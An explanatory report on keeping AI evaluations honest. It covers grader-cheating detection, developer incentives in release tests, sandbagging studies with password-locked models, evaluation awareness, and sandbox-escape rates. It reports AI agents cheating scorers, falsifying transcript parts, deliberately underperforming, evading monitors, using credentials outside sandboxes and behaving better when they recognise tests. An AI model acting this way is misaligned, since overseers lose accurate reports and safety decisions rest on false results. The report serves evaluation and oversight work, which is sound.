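**Each run should start in a fresh, isolated environment** with no access to the answers, the scorer or other runs. When the agent has finished, the evaluator copies the submission to a separate machine and scores it there. This mostly takes engineering time, especially for tasks where the scorer has to run code the agent wrote. Isolation doesn't stop a check from accepting empty work, or a model from using an answer it memorised in training. It can also fail without anyone noticing, as it did with OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents, so evaluators need to test it.

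Before using a scorer, the evaluator tests it on every task by submitting a blank answer, a plausible wrong answer and a known correct one. Only the correct one should pass. These checks take little compute because no model has to run.

If a correct answer fails, the task may be impossible, like some in SWE-bench Verified. Such tasks are worth removing even if they affect every model equally, because they give agents a reason to cheat. METR found that the OpenAI agents that started looking for a way to cheat had usually been given a task that was impossible by mistake.

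The evaluator should then tell a capable agent to get a passing score by any means inside a closed environment. This costs about as much as an ordinary evaluation run. Wang has also published BenchJack, a tool that scans benchmarks for such weaknesses. A failed attack doesn't prove that the scorer is sound. A stronger model may find a way in later, so the evaluator should repeat the attack with each new generation of models.

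**Read a sample of runs.** A small random sample easily misses rare cheating. If c of N runs involve cheating, a sample of n runs misses all of them with a probability of about

(1 − n/N)^c.

The BrowseComp test had 11 cases among 1,266 problems, each run once. A reviewer who read 100 random runs would have had about a 40% chance of missing every case, and reading about 300 would have reduced that chance to 5%. It is more efficient to read suspicious runs first, such as successes on the hardest tasks or runs that used far more tokens than usual, and then add a random sample to catch cheats that look ordinary.

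AI judges can do the initial screening for cheating. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, used one to help give each of its 1,300 runs a suspicion score. Scores near 0 meant honest work, about 0.3 marked the first action that looked like an attempt to cheat, and 0.85 or more meant that the submitted work deliberately bypassed the check. Distinguishing apparent attempts from cheating in the submitted work is useful because an agent may look at a shortcut and then do the task properly.

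People still have to check what the judge flags. METR usually combines AI models, keyword searches and manual checks, followed by review by several people. A full evaluation of about 1,000 runs takes at least one to two weeks, including set-up and repairs. Unusual cases can take far more resources. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate the Hugging Face incident, including experiments. It also had to delegate much of the reading of some 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

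Reading transcripts also misses cheats that leave no clear trace. In *BAITBENCH*, agents identified the shortcut or questioned the method's validity in only 59.3% of the 681 runs that both judges labelled as cheating. Also reading the model's private reasoning may help. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites Thaman's finding that 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale, which often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Evaluators should also keep logs that the agent can't edit, because METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated in the Hugging Face case.

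The evaluator should report both scores, since calculating the second takes little extra work once reviewers have marked the cheating runs. It should also publish the number of cheating runs and the definition of cheating, preferably one written before anybody saw the results. Otherwise, the evaluator may be tempted to call a clever solution cheating because a rival's model found it. Both scores will still include any undetected cheating.

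The evaluator can rerun the test without internet access, using local copies of any documents and software the tasks legitimately need. This may require repeating the full evaluation, though rerunning only the flagged tasks is often enough. A lower offline score may mean that the agent had been finding answers online, or only that it lacked a useful manual, so someone has to read the runs that changed from pass to fail.

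A web search test needs internet access, but the evaluator can block the pages that leak answers. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 and reran the 11 affected BrowseComp problems. The model still got eight right, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score too far, to 85.94%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had 11 flagged answers, but only five were still correct when Anthropic reran those problems. Evaluators therefore have to measure, for each model, the share of cheated answers it could have got honestly. A rerun can't detect answers the model already knew from its training data, and a list of blocked pages goes out of date as soon as someone posts the answers somewhere else.

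## Release tests and the developer's interest in passing

When an agent cheats the grader, its score usually comes out too high. In a test for dangerous abilities, the developer has more to gain from a score that is too low. The developer often also writes the rule for what happens after a high score, runs the test and decides who may check it.

### What a high score leads to

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, but the company's leaders can reject its advice.

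In August 2026 this rule delayed OpenAI's model Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in the unreleased model, so it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. Two days later it released the model with extra monitoring and restricted access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

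Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that contamination had inflated the score, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. A developer that wanted a low score could have discounted the first result as suspected contamination without building a new test. This is some evidence that a developer will act against its interest in a quick release. But an exceptionally capable model also attracts customers, and OpenAI itself judged its safeguards sufficient.

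Anthropic's rules have become less automatic. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around published safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. An April revision clarified that the company remains free to pause even where the policy doesn't require it (Anthropic, 2026), but outsiders can't hold the company to that option as they could to a commitment.

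The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, developers define for themselves what risk is acceptable, leave a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation, and go ahead only if the risk is within their limits. They must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market, as BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains.

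California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). Its main requirements for developers with revenues above $500 million, according to a California Legislature analysis, are to publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks and follow it. With each new model, they must also describe their risk assessments and disclose whether outsiders took part and whether the model reached any danger threshold. Under both the code and the law, developers set their own limits rather than having to keep a model below a prescribed score, and the authorities can check whether they kept to those limits.

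### How a developer could pass without being safe

A developer can get a low score by not trying very hard. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each hacking task on each attempt. It will score about 20% on a test that allows one attempt per task. A criminal who uses the model to make five independent attempts at each task, and can recognise a success, will solve about 67% of them (1 − 0.8⁵).

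Real release tests have had gaps of this kind. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or letting the model reason step by step. It thought the risk of a seriously low result was small, and began tracking such gaps. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and expected more elicitation to raise the scores. There is no sign in either case that anyone wanted a low result.

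The developer could also let outsiders test an early version. Testers often start on a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, because they need time before the launch. If later training adds a dangerous ability, the test results will be wrong for the product even if they were correct for the checkpoint. Llama 4 Maverick's ranking had the same fault, because the score came from a version that readers couldn't download. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside testers of o3 received both early checkpoints and the final candidates for launch. That is good practice, though a final version is of limited use to testers with little time left. They can at least rerun a sample of tasks on the exact version that goes on sale.

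Developers have openly changed their thresholds several times. In 2025 OpenAI cut its danger levels from four to two and removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to more closely match the threat it was worried about.

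Such changes can correct a badly set threshold, but they are suspicious when they let through a model that the old threshold would have stopped. Readers can check for this by applying the old definition to the new model if the company keeps both versions public, as Anthropic does. Removing levels makes this check harder. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that the discarded "Low" and "Medium" levels had given people a scale for thinking about how dangerous a model was.

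A developer that chooses its own tests may not need to change anything else to pass. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the capability tests, which leaves the company free to pick them. The EU code requires independent outside evaluation, but it has an exemption with a similar weakness. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a Wikipedia article copied on Kris Yotam's wiki, a developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, which it shows partly through comparable benchmark scores. A developer that understated its model's abilities might therefore avoid the testing that could reveal this. There is no known case of a developer using the exemption this way.

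Finally, a developer could train the model to do badly on the test. Researchers have shown that this works, but no AI company has been publicly confirmed to have done it to get a model released. The best-documented case of a company rigging a safety test in this way comes from the car industry.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation to Volkswagen over nearly half a million diesel cars. The company had installed software that used the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to detect when the car was undergoing an emissions test. The emission controls worked fully during a test, but the software weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted 10 to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as the rules allowed.

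Laboratory tests could not reveal the cars' high emissions on the road, because the cars ran clean in the laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by measuring cars on the road. According to the EPA, Volkswagen then spent about a year blaming technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. It admitted the truth only when regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation.

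A road test can measure a car's emissions because the car pollutes whenever someone drives it. A model that could help make a weapon may show no sign of it in millions of ordinary conversations, so comparing its test results with everyday use is much less informative, and the evaluator has to bring out the hidden ability.

### Detecting a model trained to underperform

*AI Sandbagging*, first published by van der Weij and his colleagues in 2024, was an early demonstration that models can underperform on selected tests. They prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while maintaining their scores on tests of harmless abilities. They also trained models to hide particular abilities unless the prompt contained a password, and the models then hid knowledge on a dangerous-knowledge benchmark that was not used in that training. They had only mediocre success in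 getting a model to imitate a weaker model's answers.

By December 2025 that last technique worked well. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set two teams of three or four people against each other. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they received a password. A blue team had to find those two without knowing how the red team had trained any of the models. It had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, then another 80 in which it could also train the models.

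The red team had trained both underperforming models, Cedar and Oak, to imitate a real but much smaller model, so their wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes. In one question, Cedar had to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones. It gave the correct answer, 11, when the prompt included the password, but without the password it counted the trombones as one instrument and answered 8.

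The table shows how likely the blue team thought it was that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | What it was | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
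| Yew | Harmless small model disguised as a larger one | 95% | 95% |

Before it could train the models, the blue team classified only Oak correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and said only Cedar should be deployed. Most of the errors came from reading transcripts, because odd habits looked like signs of deception. The team also used probes, simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. Probes gave better evidence than transcripts, but harmless double negatives also triggered them, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

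Training worked best, and one correct worked example from the test was enough to restore full performance in both underperforming models. The blue team identified Cedar as sandbagging this way, but ran out of time to try a hacking example on Oak, which restored Oak's performance only after the game. Training on other kinds of task did not work, nor did training the models not to refuse. The worked examples also raised some scores of harmless models, including Baobab's on GPQA Diamond, so a rise alone doesn't prove sandbagging. Even with training, the team classified only two of the five models correctly.

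These false alarms matter a lot to anyone who wants to accuse a developer of fraud, but less for the release decision, which depends on what the model can do. An evaluator can train the model on a few worked examples and use the higher score without knowing why the first one was low. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training as a short-term precaution.

It is unclear how well this would work in a real release test. The study had only one blue team and ten models, including those in a practice game, which is too few to estimate error rates. Models with a password may also be easier to restore than models that underperform for other reasons.

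Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes how training may fail to correct a model's underperformance. Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model underperforms on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task is left out of training, and the low score may remain. People may also be unable to write good enough training examples once a model is better than they are at the task.

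Monitoring a model's reasoning is not enough to rule out deliberate underperformance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that when researchers told Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform without being detected.

The EU code gives regulators a starting point. Its Appendix 3.2 requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and matches what likely misusers could do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The appendix mentions extra training only as one example among several, so a developer could argue that better prompts were enough. A stricter standard would require training on worked examples for the most dangerous abilities. It would also require the developer to publish how the score changed with more attempts, better tools and more training, because a score that is still rising when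 the test ends understates the model's ability.

### Acting below the danger threshold

Since elicitation is never perfect, a developer can introduce safeguards before the measured score reaches the danger threshold. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a true ability of 50, and the model under test is at 55 but scores only 43 because elicitation was weak. A developer that adds safeguards at a measured score of 50 would release this model without them, while one that adds them at 40 would have them in place.

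In general, an action line set m points below the threshold catches every dangerous model whose score is no more than m points too low. Safe models bear the cost:

| True ability | Measured score | Action line at 50 | Action line at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 43 | Dangerous model missed | Safeguards applied |
| 51 | 38 | Dangerous model missed | Dangerous model missed |
| 45 | 44 | Released normally | Safeguards applied needlessly |
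| 35 | 33 | Released normally | Released normally |

The model with a true ability of 45 gets needless safeguards partly because its developer tested it well. With careless testing, it might have scored 38 and avoided them. A fixed margin therefore rewards weak elicitation, unless the evaluator uses a smaller margin for developers who can show that more effort no longer raises the score.

The right width depends on how large a loss each mistake causes. If safeguards cause a loss of 1 unit and prevent a loss of 50 units when the model is dangerous, they are worth having whenever the chance of danger is above 2%. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that one safeguard, monitoring a model, takes about 20% as much computing power as running it. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including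 work to defend computer systems.

Developers already sometimes take precautions before concluding that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI tightened Astra's security when it could no longer rule out the Critical level, more than three weeks before it was convinced that the model had reached that level. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out had become difficult and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk.

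A margin protects well against error but poorly against fraud, because a dishonest developer that knows safeguards start at 40 can train its model to score 39.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and real reductions in ability

A developer can also lower a dangerous score honestly, by making the model less dangerous. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model still did far better than its predecessor, which scored 33%.

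If Kimi never learned some of the skills, its ability fell along with its score, which is not gaming. If it kept the skills but stopped using them on the test, the lower score is misleading. The two scores alone can't show which happened.

Extra training could show whether filtering had removed a model's hacking skills. The evaluator would train the filtered and unfiltered versions on the same few worked examples, then score both on hacking tasks that neither had practised. If the filtered version caught up almost immediately, the skills were probably still there. If it needed a large amount of new hacking material to catch up, the skills had been removed. The evaluator needs the unfiltered version for comparison because even harmless models can improve a little with this kind of training.

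Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November (Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026), so anyone, including attackers, can now train the filtered version. The decision to release a downloadable model should depend on its score after such training. The value of the filtering depends on how much time, skill and data an attacker would need to undo it.

### Outside testers and their independence

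Outside testers have less to gain from a false result than the developer does, but they need the developer's permission to see anything that isn't public. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to its page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. When METR reviewed four companies' internal models in early 2026, it could disclose only the non-public information that the companies approved, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

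Evaluators with deep access can find problems that they would miss by testing only the public product. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its system for monitoring agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators had no right to reveal what it had removed. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

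In November OpenAI gave four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) longer-term access. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for Apollo, which will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

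Apollo will also see relevant training data and records of changes to the training. Its task is to find out whether models could secretly work against their developer, but this access would also help expose a developer that had trained a model to fail. Such training might show up in the training data even if it couldn't be detected from the finished model's answers.

Critics say the access is much narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen its own, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;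 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies have agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

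The Accord names no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company can therefore choose the firm that audits it, as Gujarat's industrial plants once did. Companies could adopt the remedies tested in Gujarat, such as random assignment of auditors and payment from a common pool, without waiting for a law. A common pool would make it harder for one company to punish an auditor for an unfavorable report.

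Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026 a dispute broke out over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but had not said what he had done wrong. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

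OpenAI said that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the company telling the Wall Street Journal that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. The company agreed with the researchers' recommendations on outside evaluation and said it remained committed to such evaluation.

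OpenAI has not published details of what the three did, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either way, employees who don't know which conversations could get them fired will probably tell auditors less. Agreeing on written rules before the work starts would help both sides. OpenAI's new arrangement with Apollo lists approved employees, and Apollo must involve the company before a substantive conversation with anyone else. That makes the limits clearer, but it could discourage someone who wants to report a problem without the company knowing.

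### Published methods and penalties

A developer that publishes its test methods and the exact version tested lets others repeat the work and spot weak elicitation. Details that would help an attacker, or help a developer train for the test, have to stay private, but a regulator or auditor can receive them in confidence. Publication is most useful before the result is known, because the developer then can't choose its tests or threshold to suit the score.

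Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes a prohibited false statement. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and exempted false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The exemption protects a developer whose honest test underestimated a model's capabilities. But the state would have to distinguish poor elicitation from deliberate underperformance, which the blue team struggled to do even with full access to the models.

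A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered by these rules. If a developer thought it had a one in ten chance of being caught, the expected fine would be at most $100,000, which is small compared with the value of launching a leading model a month earlier. By comparison, Volkswagen agreed in 2017 to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties. The Californian penalty also depends largely on what the developer promises in its framework, so a company can reduce its exposure by promising less.

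## Release tests that the model recognises as tests

A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen had to write software to detect an emissions test. The model can learn this partly because its training includes so many scored tasks. If it also behaves differently when it recognises a test, an honest developer who tests carefully can still get a misleading result.

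How misleading depends on two things. Suppose a model recognises a share q of its tests, and mistakes a share r of real conversations for tests. It misbehaves at rate a when it believes it is in a test and at rate b when it doesn't. Its overall rate of misbehaviour is then qa + (1 − q)b in the test and ra + (1 − r)b in real use. If the tasks are otherwise alike, the test result is off by

(q − r)(a − b).

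Suspicion of a test changes the model's behaviour if it misbehaves 7% of the time when it suspects one (a) and 34% of the time when it doesn't (b). If it suspects a test in 80% of test runs (q) and 5% of real conversations (r), it will misbehave in about 12% of test runs but about 33% of real conversations. The two rates would be the same if the model behaved the same either way, however good it is at spotting tests, or if it suspected real conversations as often as tests.

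The formula doesn't include whether the model mentions its suspicion. Evaluators still want to know, because what a model writes is often their only evidence of what it has recognised.

### Measuring recognition

The simplest way to check whether a model recognises tests is to show it a transcript and ask whether it comes from one. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. On ordinary chats, the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77, a little below the human reviewers' 0.81. All the models answered "test" too often, and sometimes the question itself gave them a clue.

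In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, according to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*. A model that called every conversation a test would identify 100% of evaluations, so this rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model mistakes ordinary use for a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report both rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They also had a second AI model check GPT-5.2's chain of thought for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how somebody is overseeing or grading it.

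| Source of the transcripts | Called a test when asked | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Tests for secret scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating the grader | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 100% | 29% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 1.5% |

The model could identify nearly every test when asked, but it reasoned about oversight far more in some tests than in others. The results also depend on what is counted. In the tests for cheating, 76% of runs contained metagaming, but the model explicitly said in only 1.2% of runs that this was a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends.

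A model can also correctly identify a test for a shallow reason. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open-weight models whether prompts were tests. On ordinary chats, 24 of them did better than guessing, and the best scored 0.71. The researchers then used prompts in which some real requests looked like exam questions and some test questions looked like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.62, and several of the stronger models dropped to about the level of guessing because they had mostly been recognising exam formatting.

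The model's reasoning shows what it noticed unprompted only if it wrote that down. In the UK institute's tests, Opus 4.6 disclosed that it suspected an evaluation in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11% for its predecessor. Even if all those disclosures came in tests it had recognised, it would not have disclosed its suspicion in roughly 97% of the tests it could identify.

Evaluators who can see inside a model can look for recognition that it doesn't mention. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models this way. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts, one telling the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They recorded the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) at the end of each prompt and averaged the differences:

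v = (1/16) · Σ (h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻))

Here h(x) is the list of activations for prompt x, and xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ are the real-user and evaluator versions of pair i. Projecting a new prompt's activations onto v shows whether they are more like those of the real-user versions or the evaluator versions.

At the best layer, this internal signal separated real chats from test questions in all six models, with scores above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to questions from an honesty benchmark contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested. A stronger signal on a question did not make a remark about testing much more likely. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than the correlation for a random direction.

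The models may have recognised the tests without showing it in their output. The internal signal may also partly reflect writing style, since real chats read very differently from benchmark questions. Nayan and colleagues cite earlier research in which a related kind of probe, trained to tell benchmark questions from chats, mainly detected the format. In their own work, only one of 15 correlations between different measures of awareness was significant, so an evaluator can't substitute one measure for another.

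### The 43% figure for Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Both voiced suspicions of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic said this made the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

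The company also published a figure based on the model's internal signals. An investigator with tools for reading those signals reviewed each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the signals linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

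These figures come from a post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The post argues that Anthropic's confusing wording and incomplete results make it unclear how common awareness was, and that the company says almost nothing about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

The second objection is more serious. The 43% is the share of tests in which the judge inferred from the readouts that recognising the test influenced a "substantive choice". It leaves out tests that the model recognised but carried on with regardless, which would score 5 or less. It also doesn't measure how many results were misleading, because the choice could be to behave well, to behave badly or to do the task in a different order. The judge's inference is weaker evidence than rerunning the scenario without the awareness and seeing what changes.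 In the formula's terms, the figure mixes q with the difference between a and b, and neither can be recovered from it.

Another of Anthropic's results shows why the missing information matters. The company put its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment they were not supposed to leave. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Most of the scenarios could not be solved any other way, and a model that suspected a test might well notice this. But Opus 5.5 had a much lower awareness score and did almost as well, at 3.3%, so growing suspicion is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

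Anthropic judged the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations to be low, based on its own audits, outside tests, monitoring during training and transcripts of internal use.

### Evidence that recognition changes behaviour

Researchers can measure this effect by running the same task with and without a sign that it is a test, as they do for stated consequences. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a programming environment that contained a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With the same opening line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

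An evaluator who used only the version with the extra line would find that cheating fell by 46 percentage points between the two models. Without the line, it fell by 23 points. Fable 5.2 looks better either way, but half of the 46-point drop depends on telling it about the test.

This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but other results in the post support it. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across a set of planted temptations, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scorer happened to have a flaw. Overall, peralice estimated that Fable 5.2 exploited weak graders and overstated its results about as often as Opus 5.5. The low cheating rates that Gray Swan reported for the newest models may therefore be partly due to the models recognising the test, though nobody has checked this.

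Several open models also refuse more requests when told they are being tested. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, gave four such models the same requests in English and five Indian languages. A note that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation raised refusals of harmful requests by 13.8 percentage points on average, and refusals of harmless ones by 3.9.

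Any mention of an audience might have made the models careful, so the researchers compared two milder notes. One said that the company logged responses to improve its service, and the other said that its safety team reviewed the logs. The models' refusal rate for harmful requests was 4.6 points higher with the note about the safety team. This difference better estimates the effect of a subtle clue, because neither note mentioned a test.

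Nayan and colleagues found that 35 open models complied with harmful requests 18.0% of the time on average without any warning, 13.2% when warned that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when warned that the situation was real. Researchers who test only a warning about grading can therefore mistake a general reaction to warnings for a reaction to tests.

Researchers can also try to change whether a model believes it is being tested by editing its chain of thought while it works. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, removing remarks about testing led to more covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking rules, and adding such remarks led to fewer, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*. The study's main result was that new training cut the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 from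 13.0% to 0.4%. The editing experiment suggests that some of this reduction came from the model getting better at recognising tests and might not carry over to real use.

#### Models that did worse in the test

A study by the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published on 3 November 2026, found that models behaved worse in a test than in real use, whereas the evidence above suggests that recognisable tests make models look safer than they are. The study compared six models' scores on a test of whether agents respect warnings with their behaviour in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

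The models often recognised the test. Depending on the model, they mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. But many misidentified its purpose. Some identified it as a test of resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. A model that makes this mistake has a reason to ignore a warning it finds in a file, and the test counts ignoring the warning as a failure.

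| What the model thought the test measured | Runs in which it respected the warning |
|---|---|
| Respect for warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| Resistance to prompt injection (wrong) | 22.8% |
| All runs | 46.1% |

The models weren't assigned these beliefs at random, so in some runs careful reading of the scenario might have led to both a correct guess and good behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen also warn that their matching of test cases to real ones is approximate and that six models are a small sample. Still, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test could help to compare models even though it gave the wrong rate for each.

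#### Models that hardly react

Some models show almost no effect. Garg and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sheshadri and others in which only five of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% between conditions. The three models that Chaudhary told about "unlearning" also hardly reacted. Researchers in India found larger gaps when they compared prompts that hinted at monitoring with prompts that ruled it out. Across ten models, the average gap in rule-following ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points, as Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*. The researchers had worded the rules differently for each topic, which may explain some of the variation.

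Much of the disagreement goes away once the studies are read as measurements of different models under different cues. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 are close relatives, and one reacted strongly to a line that the other almost ignored. An evaluator can't assume a general correction, such as adding ten points to every rate of misbehaviour, because even the direction varies:

| What the model does after recognising a test | How the result misleads |
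|---|---|
| Behaves more carefully than usual | It looks safer than it is |
| Misreads the purpose and follows the wrong rule | It looks less safe than it is |
| Finds the answers to the benchmark | It looks more capable than it is |
| Holds back on a dangerous task | It looks less capable than it is |
| Carries on as usual | It doesn't |

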